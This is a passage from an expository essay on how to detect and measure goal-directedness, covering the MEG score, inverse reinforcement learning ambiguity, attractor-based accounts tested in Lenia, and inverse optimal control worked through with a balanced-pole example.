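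The thermostat's behaviour depends on when we make the change. If someone rewires an installed furnace so that it cools the house, the thermostat will keep turning it on as the house gets colder. But if the engineers had known about the reversed furnace, they would have reversed the switch as well. So the thermostat passes the test only if we count its designers as part of the system.

As MacDermott and colleagues point out, the test gives only a yes or a no, and someone has to label each variable by hand as an ordinary variable or a mechanism. The labels can decide the result. For example, a ball in a valley rolls the other way if we tilt the valley. The ball has adapted its policy if we label the slope as part of the mechanism that turns movement into height, but it has followed the same policy throughout if we label the slope as an ordinary variable that affects its movement.

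### Scoring a goal by its predictions

A strict expected-utility maximiser always chooses an action with the highest expected utility. If a mouse wants cheese and knows where it is, one wrong turn in a hundred is enough to refute the model. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure how well a goal predicts behaviour when the agent could have any level of competence. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

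For each expected utility that some policy could attain, they take the most random policy that attains it. The idea is to assume nothing about the system beyond its goal and how well it does. For a single decision $d$ in situation $s$, these policies have the form

$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',s]}}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures competence. At $\beta=0$ the choice is completely random, and as $\beta$ grows the policy takes the best action more and more reliably. With $n$ available actions, the score of an actual policy $\pi$ is

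$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d\mid s)-\log\tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

This is the average improvement in the log-probability of what the system does when we predict it from the goal and not by a uniform guess. (For several decisions, one adds up the improvements.)

Consider a mouse with cheese to its left or right, with equal probability. Utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the mouse goes the right way 90% of the time. The best-fitting $\beta$ is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, which also gives a 90% chance of going the right way. The goal hypothesis then has an average log-probability of

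$$0.9\ln 0.9+0.1\ln 0.1=-0.325,$$

while a uniform guess gets $\ln 0.5=-0.693$. The difference is 0.368 nats, a nat being the unit of information when logarithms are natural. If the mouse makes ten moves and nine are towards the cheese, the record is about 40 times as probable under the goal hypothesis as under a fair coin. MacDermott and colleagues work through the case of a mouse that is right 80% of the time, which scores 0.19, and one that is always right, which scores the maximum of 0.69.

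A mouse that always turns left is perfectly predictable, but it scores 0 when utility depends on finding the cheese. It finds the cheese only half the time, so no value of $\beta$ predicts its turns better than a coin flip would. If utility depends on the direction itself, the same mouse scores 0.69. This is Shah's construction again, and it shows how much the score depends on the choice of variables.

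MEG also stays the same when we multiply the utility function by a constant or add a constant to it, as any measure should if the zero point and unit are arbitrary. Older methods don't have this property if we plug a utility function directly into them. For the mouse that is always right, the average log-probability would be −0.13 with payoffs of 1 and −1, and −0.018 with payoffs of 2 and −2, so the mouse would appear keener on cheese only because we had changed the unit.

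MEG measures the evidence for a goal against a uniform guess, which is easy to beat. A rolling ball scores as well as the best mouse if we treat its direction as a decision and assume it prefers to be lower. The rule "follow the smell, with a 10% chance of error" also predicts the mouse that chooses correctly 90% of the time exactly as well as the goal does. Deciding between a goal and a mechanism therefore still requires something like Orseau's comparison.

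### Many goals for one behaviour

Even if a system clearly has some goal, its behaviour may not reveal which one. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the classic analysis in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), where the problem is to recover a reward function from an optimal policy. Let $R$ list the reward for each state and let $P_a$ contain the probabilities of moving between states under action $a$. We label the actions so that the policy takes $a^*$ in every state. If $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay, the total future reward from each state is $V=(I-\gamma P_{a^*})^{-1}R$. The policy is optimal if and only if

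$$P_{a^*}V\;\ge\;P_aV\quad\text{in every state, for every action }a.$$

A reward of zero everywhere makes $V$ zero, so it satisfies this condition for every policy, as does any other constant reward. Ng and Russell therefore had to add further criteria, such as preferring rewards under which departing from the policy would lose a lot of reward.

The problem gets worse if the agent might be irrational. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, 2018) treats a policy as the result of a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into behaviour. A mouse that runs to cheese may like cheese and plan well, or it may hate cheese and always choose the worst action. It may also have no preferences and a planner that makes it run to cheese regardless. All three combinations of reward function and planner produce the same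 policy, so no amount of observation can tell them apart.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the simplest pair of planner and utility function need not be the sensible one, because one can make a degenerate pair from the policy itself and a few extra lines of program. One such pair combines Shah's utility function with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate utility. The true pair may well be longer, since it has to specify both what a person values and how that person tends to go wrong. A preference for simplicity can therefore count against Shah's construction only if we have already fixed how agents plan, as Orseau and colleagues do when they assume $\varepsilon$-greedy choice.

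MEG has a version of this ambiguity by design. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time gets the same score, 0.368, as one that finds it 90% of the time, but with a negative $\beta$. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that either record is unlikely to be an accident, and note that one could make the score negative for anything that does worse than chance.

Their experiments also showed that a different goal can predict an agent's behaviour better than the one they had optimised it for. They used a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent tries to reach one corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. As they widened the goal from one square to four, the optimal policy's score for the true goal fell, because more policies would have done well at the easier task. But when an algorithm searched for the utility function that best predicted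 the same behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal consisting of only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the full goal did.

Means and ends can be just as hard to tell apart. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a later variable only through an earlier one, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier variable as towards the later one. So someone working towards a result next week will also look as though they care about tomorrow. We can therefore detect goal-directedness without waiting until next week, but we can't tell whether they care about tomorrow for its own sake.

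Changing the circumstances can separate some of these hypotheses. However, MEG scores a policy only in the situations it actually encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may lead into different parts of an environment and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like Kenton's might distinguish real goals from goals that merely correlate with them, and that looking inside the system might also help.

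### Is the measure objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. They begin by varying the mouse example. If there is no cheese in the grid, every way of walking about is equally good for getting cheese, so we can't tell a cheese-seeking mouse from an aimless one. If we replace the mouse with a stone, its behaviour is as good as anything else it could do, because it can't move. If we replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random behaviour again looks the same as optimal behaviour.

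MacDermott and colleagues proved in Proposition 3.3 that a system scores 0 for any utility function its decisions can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may deal with the stone, but object that 0 is then also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but they are equal because none of them provides any evidence of a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard are less sure about the black hole, since the mouse does move and its moves lead to different states. Proposition 3.3 requires that there be no causal path from the decision to whatever determines utility, and a graph of this case might contain such a path. But the score follows directly from the definition of MEG. If both directions have the same expected utility, then $\pi_\beta$ chooses each with probability 1/2 for every $\beta$, and the score is 0. The result changes only if we count falling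 in from the left and from the right as different outcomes, and then a mouse that always goes left may get a positive score.

I think the examples therefore fail as counterexamples to the formula, but they do show a limitation. A hungry mouse in a locked cage also scores 0, since it can't do anything about the cheese outside. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a system may have a goal even when there is no evidence of it. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a possible solution, which is to establish what a system can do and then ask how far it uses that ability for the task.

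Their deeper objection is about how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. One can always add a condition to the description of a goal and ask which version the mouse wants. They add that MEG models one agent in an otherwise random world. If two mice race for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become intractable. They conclude that a score describes how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it.

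David Abel and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about agency as a whole in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They take four conditions that others have proposed for agency: a boundary between the system and its surroundings, actions that originate in the system, a goal, and the capacity to adapt. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a reference frame, meaning choices an observer has to make beforehand. One such choice is whether to count the thermostat's designers as part of the system in Kenton's test.

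The scores still aren't arbitrary. Once we fix the variables, the available actions and the rival hypothesis, everyone will calculate the same score, such as 0.368 for a mouse that finds the cheese 90% of the time. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using such measures as practical tools, as long as people state their assumptions.

### Measuring goals by the shape of a basin

Another approach looks for goals in the geometry of attractors instead of in utility functions. Francis Heylighen (2023), in *The meaning and origin of goal-directedness*, proposed that a system is goal-directed to the extent that perturbations don't push it out of its basin of attraction. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, report that he derives several traditional signs of a goal from this idea, including persistence and equifinality (the tendency to reach the same end from different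 starting points). A ball in a bowl shows these signs too, so Heylighen restricts goals to systems far from thermodynamic equilibrium, which need a flow of energy to keep going.

Cool and colleagues question this restriction using Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life. Each cell in Lenia has a value $A$ between 0 and 1. At every step the rule is

$$A_{t+1}=\operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\bigl(A_t+\Delta t\;G(K*A_t)\bigr),$$

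where $K*A_t$ is a weighted average of the cells around each cell, $G$ turns that average into growth or decay, and the clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. Under some versions of the rule, compact patterns form that glide across the grid and keep their shape. Lenia has no variable for energy, so Heylighen's restriction would exclude these patterns however they behaved.

The researchers hid parts of the grid from four such patterns. Cells near a hidden region computed their averages from visible cells alone, scaled up to make up for the hidden ones. Each pattern started in the middle of ten different environments, facing each of 360 directions, and each run lasted 2,000 steps. Three of the four tended to turn away from hidden regions or slide along their edges, although nobody had designed them to. The fourth usually died when it met one. The pattern that survived longest on average, the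 Orbium, began to turn left when hidden cells came within range on its front right side.

To find out why, Cool and colleagues placed a permanent hidden patch of 3 by 3 cells at every point on each pattern's body and recorded what followed. To define recovery, they took 5,400 snapshots of each undisturbed pattern, sorted the cell values in each snapshot from highest to lowest, and measured how far these lists were from a typical one. They counted a disturbed pattern as recovered once its distance from the typical list, averaged over five steps, stayed within the largest distance in the snapshots.

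Some patches barely disturbed a pattern, while others killed it, made it spread without limit or turned it into something else. A pattern changed direction sharply only when it took a long time to recover and its shape became badly distorted on the way, though many long recoveries left the direction almost unchanged. The places where a patch caused the sharpest turns were next to those where it killed the pattern. In the fragile pattern, fatal places covered most of the front, so it usually died before it could turn.

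Cool and colleagues explain this by the shape of the attractor. Lenia's rule is the same everywhere and in every direction, so a pattern remains the same pattern wherever it is on the grid and whichever way it faces. After a disturbance near the edge of the basin, it can therefore return to its old shape with a new heading. For three of the patterns, that new heading usually led away from the hidden region. They stress that having an attractor doesn't guarantee that a pattern will turn in the useful direction.

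If the target set is defined by shape, avoiding hidden regions isn't part of the target. An observer who saw only the paths might reasonably say that the patterns want to avoid such regions, and would predict three of the four fairly well. This is a problem for reading a goal directly from an attractor, because the most purposeful-looking part of the behaviour came from a variable that the attractor leaves free. The experimenters also chose what counted as the same shape. Sorting the cell values discards their positions, so two different arrangements of the same values would count as identical. The method did, however, reliably separate intact patterns from dead or transformed ones.

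The study doesn't supply a measure of goal-directedness. Its evidence comes from four patterns and one kind of disturbance. Nobody has mapped the boundaries of the patterns' basins, which have too many dimensions to search exhaustively. Cool and colleagues suggest that features such as an attractor's dimension and the geometry near the edge of its basin might be enough to place systems on a single scale, with the ball in a bowl at the simple end, but they leave open whether this can work.

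López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, doubt that returning to an attractor is enough for agency. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurring behaviour, but the standards by which they succeed or fail come from different places. A thermostat's target comes from whoever set the dial, while a cell rebuilds the parts that keep it alive. Two systems could have identical basins of attraction and still differ in where their standards come from.

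## When is a rule that steers a system to a target also an optimal policy?

Control engineers routinely use both models for the same machine. They write down how its state changes, choose a feedback rule that turns the current state into an action, and check that the state converges to a target. They may also write down a cost and look for the rule with the smallest total. A cost is a utility with its sign reversed, so a rule with the smallest total cost is what an expected-utility maximiser would follow. (Until noise comes in at the end of this section, nothing happens by chance, so expected cost is simply cost.)

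One number is enough to show when the two kinds of rule coincide. Let $x$ be how far a balanced pole leans from upright and $u$ the correction that a motor applies, and suppose that

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x + u.$$

Without a correction, any lean grows exponentially. Under the rule $u=-kx$, the equation becomes $dx/dt=(1-k)x$. If $k$ is above 1, the pole comes upright from every starting lean, so upright is an attractor whose basin is the whole line. At $k=1.5$, for instance, the lean shrinks by 39% per unit of time.

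Each of these rules also minimises some cost, but so does any behaviour. It is more informative to ask which of the rules minimise a cost of a restricted and sensible kind.

### Why the least remaining cost is a Lyapunov function

Suppose that leaning and correcting together cost $3x^2+u^2$ per unit of time. Engineers call this the running cost. The value function $V(x)$ is the smallest total cost attainable from lean $x$ onwards. During a short time $\Delta t$, the correction $u$ incurs a cost of $(3x^2+u^2)\Delta t$ and changes the lean by $(x+u)\Delta t$. The best possible total from there is the value function at the new lean, so

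$$V(x)=\min_u\bigl[(3x^2+u^2)\Delta t+V\bigl(x+(x+u)\Delta t\bigr)\bigr].$$

For small $\Delta t$, the last term is close to $V(x)+V'(x)(x+u)\Delta t$. We can cancel $V(x)$ from both sides and divide by $\Delta t$, which leaves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation for this problem:

$$0=\min_u\bigl[3x^2+u^2+V'(x)(x+u)\bigr].$$

In general, the running cost is a function $\ell(x,u)$ and the state changes at a rate $f(x,u)$, so the bracket is $\ell(x,u)+V'(x)f(x,u)$. If the state has several dimensions, the gradient of $V$ replaces $V'$.

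The bracket is smallest at $u=-V'(x)/2$. If we try $V=px^2$, then $u=-px$ and the equation reduces to $3+2p-p^2=0$, so $p$ is 3 or −1. Total cost can't be negative, so $p=3$ and the optimal rule is $u=-3x$. As a check, $dx/dt=-2x$ under this rule, so $x^2$ shrinks as $e^{-4t}$. The running cost is $3x^2+9x^2=12x^2$, and its total is $12x_0^2/4=3x_0^2$, where $x_0$ is the starting lean, which matches $V(x_0)$.

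Along the optimal path the bracket equals zero, and its last term is the rate at which $V$ changes. Therefore

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=-\ell(x,u).$$

If the running cost is positive everywhere except at the target, then so is $V$. Because $V$ also decreases until the state reaches the target, it is a Lyapunov function. This holds only if $V$ is finite and smooth and future costs count as much as present ones.

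The points where the running cost is zero also matter. Rodrigues, Henrion and Abedinpour Fallah (2018), in *An Inverse Optimality Method to Solve a Class of Optimal Control Problems*, show for a class of nonlinear systems that the state converges to some point where the running cost vanishes. That point is sure to be the target only if the cost vanishes nowhere else. In the extreme case, the running cost is $u^2$ alone. The optimal policy is then to do nothing, and the pole falls over at a total cost of zero. Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*, give a similar example in which the state doubles at every step unless the controller acts. Requiring the state to converge can repair such a problem. For the pole, the lowest-cost rule that meets this requirement is $u=-2x$.

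### Kalman's question

In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked when a given stabilising rule for a linear system minimises some reasonable cost. His paper began the study of inverse optimality, in which one starts with the rule and looks for a cost that *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (Karafyllis, Vokos and Krstic, 2024) calls "meaningful though not given a priori".

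For the pole, let the candidates be $qx^2+u^2$ with $q$ at least 0. The earlier calculation with $q$ in place of 3 gives $k=p$ and

$$q=k^2-2k.$$

At $k=3$ this gives back $q=3$. At $k=2$ it gives $q=0$, the case in which we had to require convergence. At $k=1.5$ it gives $q=-0.75$. Every $k$ above 1 stabilises the pole, but only a $k$ of 2 or more is optimal for a cost of this kind.

The Lyapunov function shows why gains between 1 and 2 aren't optimal. If $u=-kx$ is optimal, then $V=kx^2$, and the rate at which $V$ falls, $2k(k-1)x^2$, must equal the running cost. At $k=1.5$, $V$ falls at the rate $1.5x^2$, but the correction alone adds $2.25x^2$ to the running cost, so the cost of leaning would have to be $-0.75x^2$. Karafyllis and colleagues describe the optimal rules as those whose gain is the transpose of the input matrix times a Lyapunov matrix for the stabilised system. In one dimension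 every $k$ above 1 has that form, so we still need to check that the remaining cost, which is assigned to the state, isn't negative.

Kalman found a test that doesn't mention costs at all. Imagine sending a signal of frequency $\omega$ into the motor and following it through the pole and the feedback rule until it returns. The return difference is what went in minus what came back, as a fraction of what went in. A stable rule is optimal if and only if the size of this number is at least 1 at every frequency. For the pole,

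$$\left|1+\frac{k}{i\omega-1}\right|^2=\frac{\omega^2+(k-1)^2}{\omega^2+1}.$$

The magnitude of the return difference is at least 1 at every frequency exactly when $(k-1)^2\ge 1$. For a stable rule, this means $k\ge 2$. At $k=1.5$, for example, the magnitude at frequency zero is 0.5.

The return difference is also the factor by which feedback divides the response to a disturbance, so a value of 0.5 means that feedback doubles the response to slow disturbances. Kalman saw his theorem as a link between optimal control and the older view of feedback as a way to reduce the effect of variations in a machine's components.

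So in this class, an optimal rule converges and also tolerates some errors in motor strength. Kim, Todorovski and Krstić (2025) write in *Inverse Optimal Feedback and Gain Margins for Unicycle Stabilization* that optimal controllers conventionally have a gain margin from one half to infinity. This means they still work if the motor delivers only half of the commanded correction, or many times more. A pole with $k=3$ and a motor at half strength behaves as if $k$ were 1.5, and comes upright. With $k=1.5$ and the same motor, the effective gain is 0.75 and the pole falls. Kim and colleagues describe Kalman's recipe as building a stabilising controller of a suitable form and then at least doubling its gain. For the pole, doubling any $k$ above 1 gives a $k$ above 2.

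### Admitting more costs

The rule $u=-1.5x$ isn't optimal for any cost $qx^2+u^2$ with $q\ge0$. But consider

$$0.25x^2+(x+u)^2.$$

Since $x+u$ is the speed at which the lean changes, this cost penalises leaning and fast movement, with no separate penalty for effort. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation now gives $x+u=-V'(x)/2$, and $V=0.5x^2$ solves it because the coefficients of $x^2$ sum to $0.25+0.25-0.5=0$. The optimal speed is $-0.5x$, so $u=-1.5x$. More generally, the cost $(k-1)^2x^2+(x+u)^2$ makes $u=-kx$ optimal for every $k$ above 1.

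When multiplied out, this cost contains the term $2xu$, a product of state and control that Kalman's class excludes. Zanon and Bemporad prove that if we allow such cross terms, every stabilising linear rule for a linear system is optimal for infinitely many positive-definite quadratic costs, meaning costs that are positive unless state and control are both zero. But these rules aren't all robust. In *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström guarantee that half the commanded correction is enough only if the cost has no cross term. The pole with $k=1.5$ still falls when its motor is at half strength, even though its rule is optimal for some cost.

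One of Zanon and Bemporad's two proofs shows how little such a cost may add to the rule. In the pole's case it starts from $(u+1.5x)^2$, which is zero if the controller follows the rule and positive otherwise. This is Shah's utility function in quadratic form. It isn't positive definite, because a leaning pole costs nothing as long as the controller obeys. Now subtract $x(x+u)$, which is half the rate at which $x^2$ changes:

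$$(u+1.5x)^2-x(x+u)=1.25x^2+2xu+u^2=0.25x^2+(x+u)^2.$$

On any path from $x_0$ to upright, the subtracted term adds up to $-x_0^2/2$. The two total costs therefore differ by a constant that doesn't depend on the policy, so they rank the ways of bringing the pole upright in the same order. The same argument applies to the more natural cost, since $3x^2+u^2=(u+3x)^2-6x(x+u)$. As long as the pole's dynamics stay the same and it ends upright, we can't tell a cost on leaning and effort from a cost on departing from $u=-3x$.

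A different way to admit $k=1.5$ is to raise the power. Take the cost $1.6875x^4+u^4$ and suppose $V=3.375x^4$, so that $V'(x)=13.5x^3$. The best correction satisfies $4u^3=-13.5x^3$, which gives $u=-1.5x$. Substituting this back, the coefficients of $x^4$ are

$$1.6875+5.0625-6.75=0,$$

as the equation requires. For an even power $n$, the cost $ax^n+u^n$ makes $u=-kx$ optimal if

$$a=k^{n-1}\bigl[(n-1)k-n\bigr],$$

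so $a$ is at least 0 when $k\ge n/(n-1)$. This bound is 2 for squares, 4/3 for fourth powers and about 1.09 for twelfth powers. Every $k$ above 1 is therefore optimal for a high enough power. The price is again robustness, because a rule that only just qualifies with fourth powers needs its motor to deliver more than three quarters of the command.

### Building a cost from a Lyapunov function

Most machines are nonlinear, and the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation can rarely be solved for them. Even storing a solution can be impractical. Kim and colleagues estimate that storing one on a uniform grid takes at least a terabyte for a robot arm with more than three degrees of freedom. Engineers have therefore looked for rules that come with a Lyapunov function, and worked out afterwards what cost those rules minimise.

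The usual setting is a system $dx/dt=f(x)+g(x)u$ with state $x$ and action $u$. A control Lyapunov function $V$ is a function of the state that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and from any state other than the target, some action can reduce it. Let $a=V'f$ be the rate at which $V$ changes when $u=0$, and $b=V'g$ the effect of one unit of $u$ on that rate. If $b$ isn't zero, a large enough action makes $V$ fall. If $b$ is zero away from the target, no action affects that rate, so $a$ must be negative. Benachour, Stein Shiromoto and Andrieu (2018), in *Locally optimal controllers and globally inverse optimal controllers*, call this requirement Artstein's condition.

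Eduardo Sontag turned any control Lyapunov function into an explicit rule:

$$u=-\frac{a+\sqrt{a^2+b^4}}{b}\quad\text{if } b\ne0,\qquad u=0\quad\text{if } b=0.$$

Under this rule, $V$ falls wherever $b\neq 0$, because its rate of change is $a+bu=-\sqrt{a^2+b^4}$. For the pole with $V=x^2/2$, $a=x^2$ and $b=x$, so $k=1+\sqrt2$, or about 2.41. Since $k^2-2k=1$, this is the optimal rule for $x^2+u^2$. Starting from $V=x^2$ instead gives $k=1+\sqrt5$, which is optimal for $4x^2+u^2$. Halving Sontag's rule for $V=x^2/2$ gives $k\approx1.21$, which stabilises the pole but fails Kalman's test.

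Freeman and Kokotović proposed another rule, which is to choose how fast $V$ must fall and then apply the smallest correction that achieves it. If the required rate is $W(x)$, their rule is

$$u_0=-\frac{\max\{0,\,a+W\}}{b}$$

when $b\neq0$. Let $V=x^2/2$ again and let $W=0.125x^2$. Then $u_0=-1.125x$. This correction is the smallest that will do at each moment, but that doesn't make its total cost over time the smallest.

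Krstić and Bhan (2026), in *Families of Control-Cost-Parametrized Inverse-Optimal Universal Stabilizers*, show how to get from one to the other. The designer picks a function $\gamma(s)$ for the cost of a correction of size $s$. It has to start at zero and have a slope that rises from zero without limit. One then computes $\Theta(s)=s-\gamma(s)/\gamma'(s)$, inverts this function to get $\kappa$, and replaces the size of $u_0$ with $\kappa(|u_0|)$, keeping the sign. Their theorem states that the new rule is the unique minimiser of a cost of the form

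$$\int_0^\infty\bigl[q(x)+r(x)\,\gamma(|u|)\bigr]\,dt,$$

where they give formulas for $q$ and $r$, and that the smallest total is $V(x_0)$. In other words, the Lyapunov function one started from is the value function of the cost one ends up with.

With $\gamma(s)=s^4$, we get $\Theta(s)=3s/4$ and $\kappa(s)=4s/3$. The correction $-1.125x$ becomes $-1.5x$, and the running cost is

$$0.125x^2+\frac{u^4}{13.5x^2}.$$

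Under the rule, the running cost is $0.125x^2+0.375x^2=0.5x^2$. Since $x^2$ shrinks as $e^{-t}$, the total cost is $x_0^2/2$, in agreement with the theorem. Multiplying the running cost by $13.5x^2$ gives the earlier fourth-power cost. With $\gamma(s)=s^2$ instead, $\kappa$ doubles the correction, as in Kalman's recipe, and $k=2.25$. The original rule $u_0$ also stabilises the system, but the theorem doesn't show that it is optimal.

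Small errors affect the two models very differently. Krstić and Bhan train a neural network to approximate $\kappa$, and prove that the resulting controller brings the state close to the target, though perhaps not all the way. They note that the total cost can then be infinite. For example, suppose the pole's cost is $3x^2+u^2$ and a faulty sensor turns the optimal rule into $u=-3x+0.1$. The pole settles at a lean of 0.05, where the running cost is $0.0075+0.0025=0.01$ for ever. In the dynamical model the rule has nearly succeeded, but its total cost is infinite, just as it would be if the pole were left to fall. Krstić and Bhan therefore compare costs over a finite time $T$, and add $V$ at the final state to account for the cost after $T$. By that standard the faulty rule is worse than the optimal one by only $0.01T$.

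### Optimal rules that let the state diverge

The link between optimal policies and attractors also depends on how much the future counts. Suppose that the controller multiplies costs at time $t$ by $e^{-\rho t}$, where $\rho$ is the discount rate. The derivation goes through as before except for one new term:

$$\rho V(x)=\min_u\bigl[\ell(x,u)+V'(x)f(x,u)\bigr],\qquad \frac{dV}{dt}=\rho V-\ell\ \text{ along the optimal path}.$$

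$V$ now rises whenever $\rho V$ exceeds the running cost.

For the pole with $\rho=2$ and running cost $0.25x^2+u^2$, substituting $V=px^2$ and $u=-px$ turns the equation into $2p=0.25+2p-p^2$, so $p=0.5$ and the optimal rule is $u=-0.5x$. Then $dx/dt=0.5x$, and the lean grows without limit. The total cost is still finite, because the running cost, $0.5x^2$, grows as $e^{t}$ while the discount factor shrinks as $e^{-2t}$. The total is $0.5x_0^2$, compared with $0.625x_0^2$ for holding the pole at its starting lean with $k=1$ and about $1.06x_0^2$ for bringing it upright with $k=2$. The optimal controller only slows the fall, because the largest running costs come late, when they are heavily discounted.

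For this running cost, the optimal rule stabilises the pole if the discount rate is below 1.25 and lets it fall if the rate is above that. So an agent can be rational, dislike leaning at every moment, and still have no attractor at the upright position. Discounting does change what the agent wants, but decision theory allows these preferences too.

Mild discounting has the opposite effect on the rule $u=-1.5x$. At a discount rate of 1, the condition $q=k^2-2k$ becomes $q=k^2-k$, so $q$ is positive for every $k$ above 1. For $k=1.5$, $q$ is 0.75, and the rule is optimal for the ordinary-looking cost $0.75x^2+u^2$.

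| Costs admitted | Stabilising rules $u=-kx$ that are optimal | A cost for $k=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| $qx^2+u^2$, $q\ge0$ | $k\ge2$ | none |
| $ax^4+u^4$, $a\ge0$ | $k\ge4/3$ | $1.6875x^4+u^4$ |
| Positive-definite quadratic, cross terms allowed | all $k>1$ | $0.25x^2+(x+u)^2$ |
| $qx^2+u^2$, $q>0$, discount rate 1 | all $k>1$ | $0.75x^2+u^2$ |

When $q$ or $a$ is 0, we must also require the pole to come upright. The pole and the rule are the same in every row, so whether the rule counts as optimal depends on which cost functions we allow.

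### What a constructed cost describes

Engineers construct these costs for practical reasons. Zanon and Bemporad start with a linear rule that someone has already tuned well. They want to add limits, such as a motor's maximum strength, through model predictive control, in which the controller repeatedly minimises a cost over the next few steps. To keep the tuned behaviour whenever no limit applies, they compute a cost from the rule. Since the rule came first, it would be odd to describe this cost as the rule's original goal. However, two costs that fit the rule equally well can lead to different behaviour once the motor reaches its limit, so one of their methods lets the engineer choose among them.

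Some constructed costs would be strange preferences. In Krstić and Bhan's cost for the pole, a correction of size 1 costs about 0.07 at a lean of 1 and about 7.4 at a lean of 0.1. Benachour and colleagues let the designer choose the cost near the target, and then make control cheaper further away until the rest of the construction works. Rodrigues and colleagues treat the Van der Pol oscillator, which left to itself settles into a limit cycle. With position $x_1$ and velocity $x_2$, the rule $u=-x_2$ brings it to rest by adding friction, and it is optimal for

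$$x_1^2x_2^2+u^2.$$

Friction is a sensible way to stop an oscillator, but this cost function is zero whenever the oscillator is at rest, even far from the centre. It includes the product $x_1^2x_2^2$ because that term makes the equation solvable.

The cost can still partly reflect what somebody wants. In Krstić and Bhan's construction, the designer first chooses $\gamma$ according to how aggressive the controller should be, and the construction then gives both the penalty on the state, $q(x)$, and the weight on control, $r(x)$. But the preference behind $\gamma$ is the designer's, and the system that carries out the rule need not represent any cost, as a spring could carry out $u=-1.5x$ without doing so.

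Observing a system's motion may reveal little about its cost function. Kim and colleagues simulated parking a unicycle, a simple model of a wheeled robot, under several control cost functions. The unicycle took nearly identical paths to the parking place, even though the control effort under one cost function was almost three times that under another.

We learn more by changing how actions affect the world, as in Kenton's test with the mouse. Suppose the pole becomes less stable, so that $dx/dt=2x+u$, and the controller finds the new optimal rule. If its cost is $1.6875x^4+u^4$, it will raise $k$ from 1.5 to about 2.70. If its cost is $0.25x^2+(dx/dt)^2$, which penalises leaning and speed, it will raise $k$ to 2.5. If its cost penalises only departures from the old rule, it will keep $k$ at 1.5 and the pole will fall, as will a pole held by the spring.

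### Noise and partial observation

Now suppose that random gusts push the pole, adding variance $\sigma^2$ to the lean per unit of time. The pole never comes to rest, so any total cost is infinite and one minimises the average cost per unit of time instead. With the cost $3x^2+u^2$ the optimal rule is still $u=-3x$, and $V=3x^2$ still describes how costly a given lean is compared with being upright. But $V$ no longer falls all the time. Its average rate of change is

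$$-12x^2+3\sigma^2,$$

which is negative only when the lean exceeds $\sigma/2$. In place of a single target state, there is a spread of leans around upright with variance $\sigma^2/4$.

Costs that share an optimal rule without noise can also have different optimal rules with it. Noise adds a term $\tfrac12\sigma^2V''(x)$ to the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation. For a quadratic $V$ this term is a constant, so the optimal rule doesn't change. For the fourth-power cost, $u=-1.5x$ can be optimal only if $V'(x)=13.5x^3$. The new term is then $20.25\sigma^2x^2$, which nothing else in the equation cancels, so the rule is no longer optimal for $1.6875x^4+u^4$. Making it optimal again would require subtracting $20.25\sigma^2x^2$ from the running cost, which would reward small leans. Once outcomes are uncertain, it matters how much worse one lean is than another, as it does for lotteries.

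So far the controller has measured the lean exactly. If it measures only part of the state, a good rule may also need to use past readings. Zanon and Bemporad extend their theorem to this case by treating a list of recent readings and actions as the state. Any linear controller that stabilises the system using such a list is optimal for some quadratic cost. The same is true of one that adds up past errors (integral control), provided that the cost includes the accumulated error. These costs are defined on the controller's records, so they depend on the pole only indirectly.

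If the readings are noisy too, the optimal controller for a linear system with a quadratic cost has two parts, as Hurák (2020), in *Output LQR, LQG and H2 optimal control*, sets out: an estimator of the state, and a feedback rule that acts on the estimate. For a reading $y$, which is the lean plus noise, the estimate $\hat x$ changes according to

$$\frac{d\hat x}{dt}=\hat x+u+L(y-\hat x),\qquad u=-k\hat x.$$

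The first two terms predict how the pole will move, and the third corrects the estimate when the reading differs from it. $k$ depends only on the cost, and $L$ only on the noise. If the gusts are three times as intense as the noise in the readings, $L=1+\sqrt{1+3}=3$.

If $k=3$ and the controller knows the exact lean, the pole comes upright as long as the motor delivers more than a third of the commanded correction. If the controller has to use the estimate of the lean instead, and the estimator assumes the motor is at full strength, the motor must deliver more than five ninths. A motor that delivers half the correction is then too weak, even though the controller is optimal for the ordinary cost $3x^2+u^2$.

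## When can internal states be read as beliefs and goals?

The controller that balances a pole from noisy readings stores a number $\hat x$. We call this number its belief about the pole's lean because an engineer put it there to estimate the lean. For a bacterium, or a device with no design notes, we need another way to decide whether an internal state is a belief.

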